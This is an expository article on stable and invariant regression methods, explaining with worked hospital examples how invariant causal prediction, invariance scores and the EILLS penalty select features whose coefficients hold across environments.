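# Stable and invariant regression: choosing features whose coefficients hold across environments

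## Why regression coefficients change between datasets

Stable and invariant regression are methods for building prediction formulas that remain accurate when the data change. A regression is a formula that predicts one quantity, the target, from other quantities, the features. A linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. A coefficient of 2 means that the prediction rises by 2 when that feature rises by 1 and the others stay the same. Analysts usually find the coefficients by least squares, which means choosing those that minimize the average squared difference between the predicted and true values across all records. That minimum average is the regression's error.

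Least squares uses only the data at hand. A hospital in another city may have different patients or laboratory equipment, so least squares may give different coefficients there. The first hospital's formula will then predict less well in the second, sometimes badly. Statisticians call each such dataset an environment. Environments have the same variables, but the distributions of those variables (which values occur, and how often) may differ. An environment can be a hospital, a year or an experimental condition.

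### Causes, effects and hidden confounders

Whether a coefficient carries over to a new dataset depends largely on why the feature and the target are associated. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, sorted the variables of several public datasets by this criterion. In the diabetes dataset, education and former smoking influence a person's risk of diabetes. They are causal parents of the target, meaning that they cause it directly relative to the other variables in the model. Smoking acts on the body through many intermediate steps, but it counts as a direct cause if the dataset records none of them. High blood pressure and high cholesterol are anti-causal, meaning that they are effects of the target, because diabetes makes them more likely. Health insurance is also anti-causal, since the cost of treatment pushes people with diabetes to insure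 themselves.

Many variables are hard to classify as either causes or effects of the target. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin therapy can also raise a patient's weight, and a diagnosis gives people a reason to exercise and eat differently. Nastl and Hardt put such features in a separate group, "arguably causal". Outside simulations and controlled experiments, a list of causal parents therefore depends partly on judgement.

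Models very often predict a cause from its effects. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of handwriting recognition, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image and the computer has to infer the intention from the image. Medical diagnosis likewise infers a disease from its symptoms.

A feature can also correlate with the target, even if neither causes the other, because an unmeasured variable called a hidden confounder influences both. Poverty, for example, may raise a person's exposure to a pollutant and also worsen the course of a disease for reasons unrelated to the pollutant. If the dataset doesn't record poverty, the pollutant's coefficient will include part of poverty's effect on the disease.

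### Two hospitals

A small example shows how an anti-causal feature makes coefficients move. Two hospitals want to predict the severity Y of a disease. The feature X1 is a cause of the disease, and X2 is a lab reading that responds to it. Let every quantity stand for a deviation from its average, so that no constant term is needed. In both hospitals:

- Y = X1 + noise of variance 1
- X2 = Y + measurement noise of variance u

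Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its own average, and noise is random variation unrelated to everything else in the equation. In hospital A, X1 and the lab's noise u each have variance 1. Hospital B has a more mixed group of patients, so X1 has variance 2, and a cruder lab, so u has variance 4.

When we regress Y on X1 alone, the best coefficient is 1. Only the noise in Y remains, so the error is 1. Neither value depends on the spread of X1 or the quality of the lab, so both are the same in A and B.

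A regression on both features has two imperfect indications of severity. X1 differs from Y by noise of variance 1, X2 differs from Y by noise of variance u, and the two noise terms are unrelated. The best formula is a weighted average, with weight 1 − w on X1 and w on X2. The weights add up to 1 because otherwise some of the variation in X1 itself would end up in the error. Multiplying noise by a number multiplies its variance by the square of that number, so the error of the weighted average is (1 − w)² + w²u. This is smallest at w = 1/(1 + u), where it equals u/(1 + u). Hospital A therefore has coefficients of 0.5 on X1 and 0.5 on X2, with an error of 0.5, while hospital B has coefficients of 0.8 on X1 and 0.2 on X2, with an error of 0.8.

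| Features in the regression | Hospital A: coefficients | Error | Hospital B: coefficients | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 only | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 1.71 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 |

So the regression whose coefficients change, when fitted in each hospital, predicts better there than the one whose coefficient holds. A doctor who only needs predictions in A has no reason to drop the lab reading. But hospital A's formula can do worse than X1 alone when used in other hospitals. Its error in a hospital with lab noise u is (1 + u)/4, which is 1.25 in B, compared with 1 for X1 alone. This error grows without limit as u grows, while the error of the regression on X1 stays at 1 for any u.

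Pooled least squares, which is ordinary regression on all environments merged, does not remove the difficulty. With equal numbers of patients from A and B, it gives coefficients of about 0.71 and 0.29, and errors of 0.59 in A and 0.84 in B. It predicts better than X1 alone in both of these hospitals and in any other where u is below 6, but worse where u is above 6. The choice between the two regressions therefore depends on how far future environments may differ from the known ones, and the available data give little information about that. This trade-off between accuracy in known environments and stability in new ones recurs throughout the subject.

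Two papers use similar examples. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) has the same chain from X1 to Y to X2, but keeps the measurement noise at 1 and lets the noise in X1 and Y vary together. When that variance is 10, regression on both features gives coefficients of 0.09 for X1 and 0.91 for X2; when it is 20, they are 0.05 and 0.95. Regression on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever that variance is. In a toy model from *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2021), the readings shift up or down by a constant in each environment. With hospital A's formula, if a new lab reads c units too high, every prediction is c/2 too high. Pfister and colleagues also showed the same tension in simulated data, where regression on all features gave biased predictions in a new environment, and regression on the causes gave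 unbiased but less precise ones.

Lab noise can plausibly change between datasets. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* lists diagnostic tests from different manufacturers as one reason a clinical prediction model may do worse in new patients. For models that predict the time until an event, *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* reports that such differences substantially affect performance, and recommends collecting the original data with the procedures that clinicians will later use.

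### What exactly has shifted

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes while the target's distribution given all the features stays fixed. One hospital may admit older patients than another, but a patient with a given record is as likely to be severely ill in either. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a study of cancer recurrence across patient cohorts, attributes covariate shift to differences in selection criteria and in the pool of candidate patients. Under concept shift, also called Y|X-shift, the target's distribution given the features changes, so patients with identical records have different prospects in different places. Cohorts can differ in both ways at once.

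The two-hospital example contains both kinds of shift, and it shows that the kind of shift depends on which features are in the model. If only the variance of X1 rises from 1 to 2, the change is covariate shift, and the coefficients in the table's first and last rows stay the same. If u rises from 1 to 4, the distribution of severity given both X1 and X2 changes, because the same lab reading has become weaker evidence of severity. The distribution given X1 alone does not change. Unlike the set containing both features, the set containing only X1 is therefore an invariant set, meaning that its relation to the target is the same in every environment.

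Covariate shift is a natural assumption when the features cause the target, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out. Schölkopf and colleagues explained that a mechanism that turns causes into effects has no built-in dependence on how often each cause occurs, so a change in the causes is no reason to expect a change in the mechanism. This argument fails in the anti-causal direction, where we predict a cause from its effect. In the regression on X2 alone, with the lab unchanged at u = 1, doubling the variance of X1 from 1 to 2 raises the variance of Y from 2 to 3 and the coefficient of X2 from 2/3 to 3/4. The coefficient changes even though the lab works as before, because inferring severity from a reading depends on the mix of patients, which is now different.

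*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) examined 169 pairs of populations, such as two US states, in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of the pairs, it attributed more than half of the loss to a change in the target given the features. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the work to 172 pairs from eight datasets and again finds this kind of change the most common. The likely reason is missing variables. A census table omits much of what determines a person's income, whereas a photograph of a cat contains nearly everything needed to recognise it. These figures count against methods that handle only covariate shift, but they do not show that a smaller invariant set of features was available in each case.

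Even pure covariate shift can change the coefficients if the model has the wrong functional form. Suppose a response equals the square of a dose everywhere, without noise, and an analyst fits a straight line. The slope of the best line is 2 where doses lie symmetrically around an average of 1, and 6 where they lie symmetrically around 3. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020) described the general case in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*. A fitted coefficient combines the feature's own partial effect with a contribution from whatever the model omits, such as a squared term or a product of two features. That contribution depends on how the included and omitted terms correlate, which differs between environments. A feature with no effect can therefore have a nonzero coefficient in one environment and a different coefficient in another.

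Hidden confounders are a more serious problem because they can change the coefficient of a true cause. Suppose an unmeasured U raises both X and Y, with X = U + noise of variance 1 and Y = X + U + noise. The real effect of X on Y is 1, but least squares gives 1.5 if U has variance 1 and 1.75 if U has variance 3, because X is partly a proxy for U. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, simulated a more extreme case in which the average of U differs between environments. Y rose with X within every environment, yet a single regression on X across all of them gave a negative slope. The relation among X, Y and U stayed the same throughout, but an analyst can't use it without measurements of U.

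### Two groups of methods

Invariance methods come from causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to tell causes from associations. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) built a method on an observation that goes back at least to the economist Trygve Haavelmo's 1944 work on "autonomy". A target's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on other variables, provided that nobody intervenes on the target itself. This isn't guaranteed if the analyst leaves out a direct cause. The paper's procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP), tests every feature set to find those whose relation to the target holds across all the labelled environments. The set of direct causes should be one of them. The analyst need not know what made the environments differ, or which features the differences acted on.

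The conditions are still strict. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) requires the same causal coefficients in every environment, the same distribution of noise in the target, and no hidden confounding. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept a feature set only if both its coefficients and its error stay constant. In the two-hospital example, X1 passes because its error is 1 in both hospitals. The empty set, which predicts the average for everyone, fails because its error is 2 in A and 3 in B. But in the version by Arjovsky and colleagues, the noise in the target varies, so this criterion would reject even the true cause. They require only that the same predictor be optimal in every environment. Invariance methods thus differ in what they choose to hold constant.

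Stable learning addresses the more common case in which there is only one dataset, with no labels dividing it into environments, and no one knows where the model will be used. In *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018) argued that invariance methods need diverse training environments, cannot handle shifts absent from those environments, and may require a search that grows exponentially with the number of features. Their alternative borrows from studies of medical treatments, in which statisticians reweight patients so that the treated and untreated groups look alike in every other respect. Stable learning extends this to all features at once, reweighting the samples so that the features become independent of one another.

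This approach assumes that there are no unobserved confounders and that every feature is either stable or "noisy". A noisy feature adds nothing to the prediction once the stable ones are known. The lab reading X2 is neither, because it has no effect on severity but still helps to predict it when X1 is known.

Kuang and colleagues judged a model by its average error across environments and by the standard deviation of that error. Hospital A's two-feature formula has errors of 0.5 in A and 1.25 in B, so its average error is 0.875 and its standard deviation is 0.53. Using X1 alone gives an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0. The two-feature formula is better on average but X1 alone is more stable, so preferring stability needs a justification. By 2022, advocates of stable learning had offered a broad one, arguing that causal ideas can improve prediction itself wherever users need it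 to be stable, explainable and fair. Researchers had mostly presented causal inference as a way to extend machine learning from prediction to decisions.

"Stable" has no settled meaning in this literature. *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019) defines the goal of stable learning as a uniformly small error on any data point, which is stricter than a small spread across environments. *A unifying causal framework for analyzing dataset shift-stable learning algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022) applies "shift-stable" to methods that look for invariant distributions. Elsewhere in statistics, a result is stable if it recurs when the analyst repeats the procedure on new or resampled data. From here on, "stable learning" means only the methods that reweight samples to make features independent, usually without environment labels. An "invariance method"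 is one that uses labelled environments to find or favour invariant sets. Despite its name, the stabilized regression of Pfister and colleagues is an invariance method.

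## Testing which feature sets keep their coefficients

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) searches for stable features through a series of statistical tests. Peters and colleagues assumed that the target equals a constant, plus coefficients times its causal parents, plus noise that is independent of those parents. The constant, the coefficients and the distribution of the noise must be the same in every environment, but the features may change in any way. These changes, called interventions, include an experimenter fixing a feature at a chosen value or a hospital buying a cruder lab machine. The model rules out only interventions on the target itself, which would change its coefficients or its noise.

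### From tests to a list of causes

ICP has three steps:

1. Form every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether one regression of the target on those features holds in all environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals. A residual is a true value minus its prediction.
3. Report the features that belong to every set that passed.

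Each test produces a p-value, the probability, if the set is invariant, of differences between environments at least as large as those observed. A set fails if its p-value is below a significance level α, often 5%. An invariant set therefore fails with probability at most α.

Peters and colleagues proposed two ways to carry out step 2. The coefficient test fits a regression to all environments but one and predicts the target in the one left out. It then checks whether the prediction errors are larger than noise and uncertainty in the coefficients can explain. The residual test, which is faster, fits one regression to the merged data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment as in the rest.

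The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every feature on the reported list is a causal parent. Under the model, the set of all causal parents is invariant, so it passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, it is one of the sets intersected in step 3, so the list can contain only causal parents. Mistakes in the other tests don't affect this guarantee, and wrongly accepting a set can only shorten the list.

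In the two-hospital example, where X1 is the cause and X2 is the lab reading, only {X1} passes if there are enough patients, so ICP reports X1. The empty set fails because severity varies more in hospital B. Both sets that contain the lab reading fail because their coefficients and errors differ between the hospitals.

ICP also gives a range for each coefficient. It uses the merged data to compute a confidence interval for every set that passed, then takes the union of these intervals. The union contains the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α, because the set of parents may fail its test and its interval may not contain the true coefficients, each with probability at most α.

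### Why the answer may be empty

ICP often returns an empty list, which always satisfies the guarantee because it can't contain a false cause. Suppose the two hospitals have the same mix of patients, with X1 having variance 1 in both, and differ only in their labs. The variance of severity is then 2 in both, so the empty set passes. ICP reports only features that belong to every set that passed, and the empty set has none, so ICP reports nothing. The same happens whenever the target has the same distribution in every environment, which is always true when there is only one. As Peters and colleagues noted, intervening on an effect of the target only rules out that effect as a parent. Identifying the causes requires changes further up the causal chain.

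Suppose instead that the labs are identical and only the patients differ. The empty set and {X2} fail, while {X1} and {X1, X2} pass. The coefficients of {X1, X2} are both 0.5 in each hospital. ICP correctly reports X1. But {X1, X2} passed even though X2 is anti-causal, and a formula built on that set would be wrong in a third hospital with a cruder lab.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proved a general result that covers both cases. Under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the target's causal parents and none of its direct or indirect effects. First, every set containing an effect of the target must show a change between some pair of environments. This holds if, for each effect, some environment alters a mechanism on the causal path from the target to that effect. Second, every set lacking a parent must also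 show a change. The first condition fails when hospitals differ only in their patients, and the second fails when they differ only in their labs.

Even when both conditions hold, the set of parents is the smallest invariant set but not the only one. Adding the last digit of each patient's phone number to {X1} leaves the relation to severity unchanged, so the larger set is also invariant. Any method that tests only for invariance will accept both sets.

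Changing every cause is not always enough to identify them all, because their effects can cancel. Peters and colleagues gave an example with two causes, P and Q, where Y = P + Q + noise and Q = −P + a second noise term. Without intervention, P cancels and Y is the sum of the two noise terms. Setting P to 0 therefore leaves Y unchanged. Setting Q to 0 leaves Y = P + noise, which has the same distribution as before if P is distributed like the second noise term. The empty set then passes the test across all three environments. This requires an exact coincidence, and ICP's guarantee still holds when it happens, but results on recovering all the parents have to exclude this case.

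With real data, the list is often empty for more ordinary reasons. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023), by Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, describes an extension of ICP that they applied to about ten real datasets. Depending on the choice of environments, they often found that either every set failed or every set passed. Both outcomes gave an empty list, which they called "not incorrect but uninformative".

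Peters and colleagues had more success with data on 4,739 American pupils, using 13 attributes to look for what causes a pupil to complete a bachelor's degree. They made two environments by separating pupils who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college from the rest. Of the 8,192 possible feature sets, 1,565 passed. The empty set failed because the share of pupils with degrees differed between the groups. Only two attributes had 90% intervals that excluded zero: the pupil's test score, with a positive effect, and having a father without a college degree, with a negative one. The result is plausible, but it can't be used to check the method because nobody knows the true causes.

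### Comparing coefficients and errors directly

Zhang and colleagues put a number on how far a set is from meeting their criterion of constant coefficients and constant error. They call this criterion coefficient-and-risk invariance, "risk" being the statistical term for expected error. For a feature set S and an environment e, let βᵉ(S) be the least-squares coefficients and νᵉ(S) the error of that regression. The score of a set is

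I(S) = Σ w(e,f) · [ ‖βᵉ(S) − βᶠ(S)‖² + ρ · (νᵉ(S) − νᶠ(S))² ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of environments e and f. The double bars stand for the sum of squared differences between matching coefficients. The weights w(e,f) add up to 1 and are larger for pairs with more data. The number ρ, which is 1 by default, sets how much a difference in errors counts relative to a difference in coefficients. The score is zero for an invariant set and positive for any other.

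With two hospitals there is only one pair, so its weight is 1. With ρ = 1, the scores are:

| Features | From coefficients | From errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 | 0.06 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

A feature recorded in grams has a coefficient a thousand times smaller than the same feature in kilograms, so changing the units can change the size of a positive score, but not whether the score is zero.

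Another example from Zhang and colleagues shows why comparing coefficients alone is not enough. The target Y has variance 2 in both environments, and a feature equals a · Y plus noise. In the first environment, a is 1 and the noise has variance 2, while in the second, a is 0.5 and the noise has variance 1.5. Regressing Y on this feature gives a coefficient of 0.5 in both environments, even though the feature is an effect of Y and its mechanism has changed. The error part of the score detects the change because the regression's error variance is 1 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second.

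No score can make up for environments that vary too little. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with four features. X1 and X3 are the causal parents of Y, X2 influences Y only through X3, and X4 is an effect of Y. Of the three environments, one has no intervention, one changes X1, and one changes X2. The set of parents, {X1, X3}, is invariant, but so is {X1, X2}, because no environment changes the relation between X2 and X3. If all the coefficients and noise variances equal 1, {X1, X2} predicts Y with an error variance of 2 in every environment, compared with 1 for {X1, X3}. An intervention on the mechanism of X3 would change its relation to X2, and {X1, X2} would no longer be invariant.

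Six sets are invariant in this example, namely those that contain X1 and at least one of X2 and X3. Three of the six also contain X4, because no environment changed how X4 responds to Y. Only X1 is in all six, so ICP can report at most X1. X1 is a cause of Y, but {X1} is not invariant. Leaving out X3 makes its influence part of the error, which rises or falls when an intervention changes the variance of X2. Features that are certainly causes may therefore not be enough to build a stable prediction formula.

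### A change that the residual test misses

Zhang and colleagues also found a case in which ICP's residual test passes a set that should fail, however large the sample. Let Y = X1 + noise of variance 1, and let X2 = X1 + copying noise. X1 has variance 1 in environment 1 and 4 in environment 2, while the copying noise has variance 4 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2, so X2 has variance 5 in both.

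A regression coefficient on one feature is the covariance of feature and target divided by the variance of the feature. (Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together.) The covariance of X2 and Y equals the variance of X1, so the coefficient on X2 is 1/5 = 0.2 in environment 1 and 4/5 = 0.8 in environment 2. The set {X2} is clearly not invariant. But the residual test fits a single regression to the merged data. With equally many records from each environment, its coefficient is 0.5. The variance of the residual Y − 0.5 · X2 is

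- in environment 1: 2 − 1 + 1.25 = 2.25
- in environment 2: 5 − 4 + 1.25 = 2.25.

The three terms are the variance of Y, minus the covariance of X2 and Y (doubled, then multiplied by the coefficient 0.5), plus 0.25 times the variance of X2. The means are also equal, so {X2} passes. Because {X1} also passes and the two sets share no features, ICP reports an empty list, even though X1 is a cause.

The score reflects the change. Its error part is zero because the separate regressions have errors of 1.8 in both environments, but its coefficient part is (0.2 − 0.8)² = 0.36.

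This is a weakness of the residual test, not of ICP as a whole. The coefficient test would use the 0.8 from environment 2 to predict Y in environment 1, and the mean squared error would be 3.6 instead of the expected 1.8 or so. The example also depends on the two environments supplying equal numbers of records. If environment 2 supplies twice as many as environment 1, the merged coefficient is 0.6 and the residual variances are 2.6 in environment 1 and 2.0 in environment 2, a difference the residual test can detect in a large sample. In practice, approximate balance is a greater concern than exact balance because it leaves differences too small to detect in a sample of moderate size. Missing these differences can make ICP miss causal features but does not make it select false ones.

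### Testing one feature at a time

Li and Goeman (2024) showed in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* that testing each feature separately gives the same list as ICP. A feature's p-value is the largest p-value among the sets that leave it out, and ICP reports the feature if this value is at most α. Suppose that in the hospital example the p-values are 0.001 for the empty set, 0.60 for {X1}, 0.002 for {X2} and 0.01 for {X1, X2}. The sets without X1 are the empty set and {X2}, so X1's p-value is 0.002. The sets without X2 are the empty set and {X1}, so X2's p-value is 0.60. At α = 0.05, ICP reports only X1 as a cause.

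Statisticians who run many tests at once usually have to apply a stricter threshold to each, but Li and Goeman showed that ICP doesn't need one. The set of parents leaves out every non-parent, so each non-parent has a p-value at least as large as that of the set of parents. ICP can therefore list a false cause only if its test rejects the set of parents, which happens with probability at most α however many features there are.

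This view also explains why ICP finds so few causes. ICP omits a feature if any set without it passes the test, and such sets are easy to find when other features correlate strongly with it. Li and Goeman therefore derived more informative guarantees. One is a lower bound on the number of causes in any group of features. It holds for all groups at once, so an analyst can look at the data before choosing a group. In a simulation with ten features, eight of them causes, ICP reported one feature at α = 0.2. The lower bound showed, with 80% confidence, that one group of four features contained at least three causes, and the group contained exactly three. Li and Goeman also built lists that keep the average share of false causes at or below a chosen level. One such list from the same simulation had seven features, five of them causes.

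A defining set is a smallest group of features that must contain at least one cause. In the example with the noisy copy, the sets {X1}, {X2} and {X1, X2} pass the residual test. No feature appears in all three, so ICP returns an empty list. But each set contains X1 or X2, so at least one of these two must be a cause, and an analyst knows which variables to study in an experiment.

Zhang and colleagues use their score to test, for each feature k, whether any invariant set leaves k out. The test statistic is the smallest estimated score among sets without k, multiplied by the total number of records. Mixed-integer optimization finds this minimum without trying every set. In the two-hospital example, the smallest score among sets without X1 is 1, from the empty set. With 1,000 patients in each hospital, the statistic for X1 is therefore about 2,000. The smallest score among sets without X2 is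 0, so the statistic for X2 reflects only sampling noise.

The threshold has to show how large the statistic could become through sampling noise alone. Zhang and colleagues estimate it with a multiplier bootstrap, which simulates new samples by giving random weights to the records:

1. Split the data in half. Use one half to collect candidate sets that leave out k and look close to invariant.
2. In the other half, multiply each record's contribution to the estimation errors by a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This shows how far coefficients and errors might differ between environments by chance.
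3. Compute the resulting score for each candidate set and keep the largest.
4. Repeat many times. With p features, the threshold is the value that a fraction 1 − α/p of these largest scores do not exceed.

If the statistic is above the threshold, which is unlikely to happen by chance, k counts as a cause. With ten features and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 99.5th percentile. As the samples grow, the probability that the final list contains any feature that is not a causal parent falls to α or below. ICP has the same kind of guarantee, and neither method is guaranteed to find every cause. When Zhang and colleagues added nine irrelevant features to their four-variable example, only X1 exceeded its threshold. The other parent, X3, did not, because the set {X1, X2} is invariant without it.

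Dividing α by p may be stricter than necessary. Li and Goeman's argument seems to carry over, since every false cause would again require the set of parents to look less invariant than chance allows. A more serious gap is that the proof needs the candidate sets to include every invariant set without k. Zhang and colleagues proved that they do in large samples if the data are normally distributed and the analyst collects sets in order of their scores and allows for enough of them. In practice, they save computing time by resampling the data to collect the sets, a shortcut they describe as largely heuristic.

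Another version of the test also compares two quantities from the merged regression across environments: the mean residual, and the average product of each feature with the residual. For an invariant set, both are automatically the same in every environment, so comparing them only helps to detect sets that are not invariant. In the example with the noisy copy, the residuals have the same variance in both environments, but the average product of X2 and the residual is −1.5 in environment 1 and 1.5 in environment 2.

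### Curved relations and other kinds of target

Everything so far assumes a linear relation between the target and its parents. If the relation is curved, as in the earlier dose example, the linear test can reject the true parents, and the guarantee no longer holds. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017), by Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, replaces the requirement of equal coefficients with a broader one, that the environment label must carry no further information about the target once we know the features in the set. This condition also allows environments that vary continuously, such as calendar time or altitude.

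The broader condition is much harder to test. Patel compared whole conditional distributions using kernel methods, which represent a distribution without assuming a formula for it. Two natural designs for the test, run at a nominal α of 5%, rejected truly invariant sets 49.3% and 100% of the time. The design Patel finally chose came closer to 5% but still rejected too often. This matters because ICP's guarantee depends entirely on the set of parents passing its test with probability 1 − α. If the test rejects that set and accepts a wrong one, ICP can report false causes.

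Zhang and colleagues used a simpler method, replacing each feature with several fixed functions of it, such as sine waves of different frequencies, whose weighted sum can approximate a curve. The linear score then applies to the new features. Unless the sum matches the true curve exactly, even the parents' coefficients may vary a little between environments, and Zhang and colleagues offer no guarantee for this version.

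Many targets are categories or counts, for which an ordinary residual makes little sense. Kook and colleagues use score residuals, which measure how strongly each record pulls on the fitted model. In a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the score residual is the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability. For an invariant set, these residuals should be uncorrelated with the environment. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes two tests for yes-or-no targets that work with any classifier. One checks whether the true environment labels help predict the target better than shuffled labels do. The other checks whether the target helps predict the environment once the features in the set are known.

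### What the guarantees need

The first requirement is that no environment changes the target's own mechanism. If hospital B grades severity on a different scale, the set of true causes will look unstable, and usually every other set will too. ICP then selects no features, so the violation loses information but usually doesn't produce false claims. Peters and colleagues also described a remedy for when the analyst can assume that at most a few environments have such a change, without knowing which. A set then passes if it is invariant across all the environments except some group of that size.

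The environments must not depend on the target or its effects. If the target is disease severity, dividing patients by severity or by lab readings that it affects distorts the relation between severity and its causes. Dividing them by something that precedes the disease, such as the distance from their home to the hospital, is safe. Merging environments that really differ is also safe, but it makes causes harder to find.

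The basic version also assumes there are no hidden confounders. An unmeasured influence on the target is harmless if it is independent of the parents and has the same distribution in every environment, because it is then part of the noise. But in the earlier example, where X = U + noise and Y = X + U + noise, U is an unmeasured confounder. The coefficient on X changes with the variance of U, so {X} fails. The empty set fails as well, so ICP selects no features.

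Confounding can also make ICP report a feature that is not a direct cause. Suppose X1 influences Y only through X2, a hidden variable influences both X2 and Y, and the environments differ in X1. The sets {X1} and {X1, X2} are invariant, while {X2} and the empty set are not, so ICP reports X1, which is only an indirect cause. Peters and colleagues proved that under fairly general conditions, with unlimited data and barring exact cancellations, every feature ICP reports is a direct or indirect cause of the target, and never an effect of it.

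Zhang and colleagues also outlined a version for hidden confounders. It looks for coefficients that make the average product of each feature and the residual the same in every environment, instead of comparing least-squares coefficients. In the example with U, suppose U has variance 1 in both environments, while the noise in X has variance 1 in the first and 3 in the second. With the true coefficient of 1, the average product is 1 in both environments. With 1.5, the least-squares value in the first environment, the average product is 0 in the first and −1 in the second. The method can therefore recover the real effect without measuring U, but only if nothing except the amount of noise in the features differs between environments.

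## Estimating one invariant model, and the cost of the search

ICP lists features that are very likely causes, but the list may be empty or omit causes that a stable formula needs. Other invariance methods always return one complete prediction formula. They look for formulas whose coefficients hold in every environment and choose the one with the smallest error. Unlike ICP, they don't protect against false causes when the environments vary too little.

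### A penalty on leftover correlation

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, proposed a method known as EILLS. It chooses the coefficients β that minimize

Q(β) = Σₑ Eₑ[(Y − βᵀX)²] + γ · Σⱼ 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} · Σₑ (Eₑ[Xⱼ · (Y − βᵀX)])².

Here βᵀX is the prediction, Y − βᵀX is the residual, and Eₑ is the average in environment e. The first term adds up the errors in all environments, and minimizing it alone would give pooled least squares. The second term is a penalty with a weight γ that the analyst sets. 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} equals 1 if the formula uses feature j and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to selected features. For each of them, it squares the average product of the feature and the residual in every environment.

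Least squares in a single environment makes all these average products zero, because otherwise a small change in a coefficient would reduce the error. The penalty is therefore zero only if β is the least-squares solution for its selected features in every environment.

In the two-hospital example, predicting Y from X1 with a coefficient of 1 leaves the noise in Y as the residual. This noise is unrelated to X1 in both hospitals, so the penalty is zero. If the model also includes the lab reading X2 with weight w, and the weight on X1 falls to 1 − w, the average product of X2 and the residual becomes 1 − w − wu, where u is the lab's noise variance. This is zero at w = 0.5 in hospital A and at w = 0.2 in hospital B, so no single weight removes the correlation in both.

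| Coefficients on X1 and X2 | Errors in A and B, added | Penalty | Q with γ = 1 | Q with γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.71, 0.29 (pooled least squares) | 1.43 | 0.37 | 1.80 | 3.27 |
| 0.5, 0.5 (best in A) | 1.75 | 2.25 | 4.00 | 13.00 |

With γ = 1, pooled least squares still has a lower Q than X1 alone. Once γ exceeds about 1.8, every formula that uses the lab reading has a higher Q than X1 alone. Shrinking the lab reading's coefficient doesn't avoid the penalty, which disappears only when the coefficient is exactly zero. With a coefficient of 0.001, the residual is almost exactly the noise in Y, which is part of the lab reading. The average product of the residual and the lab reading is then about 1 in each hospital, and the penalty is about 2.

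The error term matters too, because a formula that uses no features also has zero penalty. Its errors add up to 5, more than those of the formula with X1, so EILLS selects X1 instead.

### When EILLS finds the right features

Let S* be the set of features in the true invariant relation, and let ε be the noise that remains in the target once we know them. Fan and colleagues call a feature outside S* spurious if it correlates with ε on average across the environments. In symbols, the set of spurious features is

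G = { j not in S* : Σₑ Eₑ[ε · Xⱼ] ≠ 0 }.

Their identification condition is that

for every set S that contains a feature from G, there are environments e and f with βᵉ(S) ≠ βᶠ(S),

where βᵉ(S) again stands for the least-squares coefficients in environment e. In words, any set that includes a spurious feature must have coefficients that change somewhere. Fan and colleagues proved that under this condition the true coefficients are the only minimizer of Q, provided that γ is large enough and the data are unlimited. Two environments can be enough. They contrast this with the theory for IRM, which asks for at least as many environments as features.

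The two simpler versions of the hospital example show how EILLS differs from ICP. If the hospitals differ only in their labs, ICP reports nothing. EILLS selects X1, because both sets containing X2 have changing coefficients and X1 predicts better than the empty set. If the hospitals differ only in their patients, ICP reports only X1. The identification condition fails in this case, and EILLS selects both features because together they have the smaller error.

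The condition can also fail when environments differ greatly. In an example from Fan and colleagues, Y has variance 1, half of it from X1 and half from noise. X2 equals s · Y plus noise of variance 1, with s = 0.5 in one environment and 2 in the other. Regressing Y on X2 alone gives a coefficient of 0.4 in both environments. The mean squared errors are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5, the same as for the regression on X1, so EILLS cannot choose between the two regressions. A criterion that also compares errors across environments, like that of Zhang and colleagues, rejects X2.

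How large γ must be depends on the average bias that spurious features cause and on how much that bias varies between environments. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cows and camels, in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. If 90% of the animals stand on their usual background in one environment and 60% in the other, a moderate γ is enough. If the shares are 90% and 89%, γ must be much larger, and the analyst needs more data.

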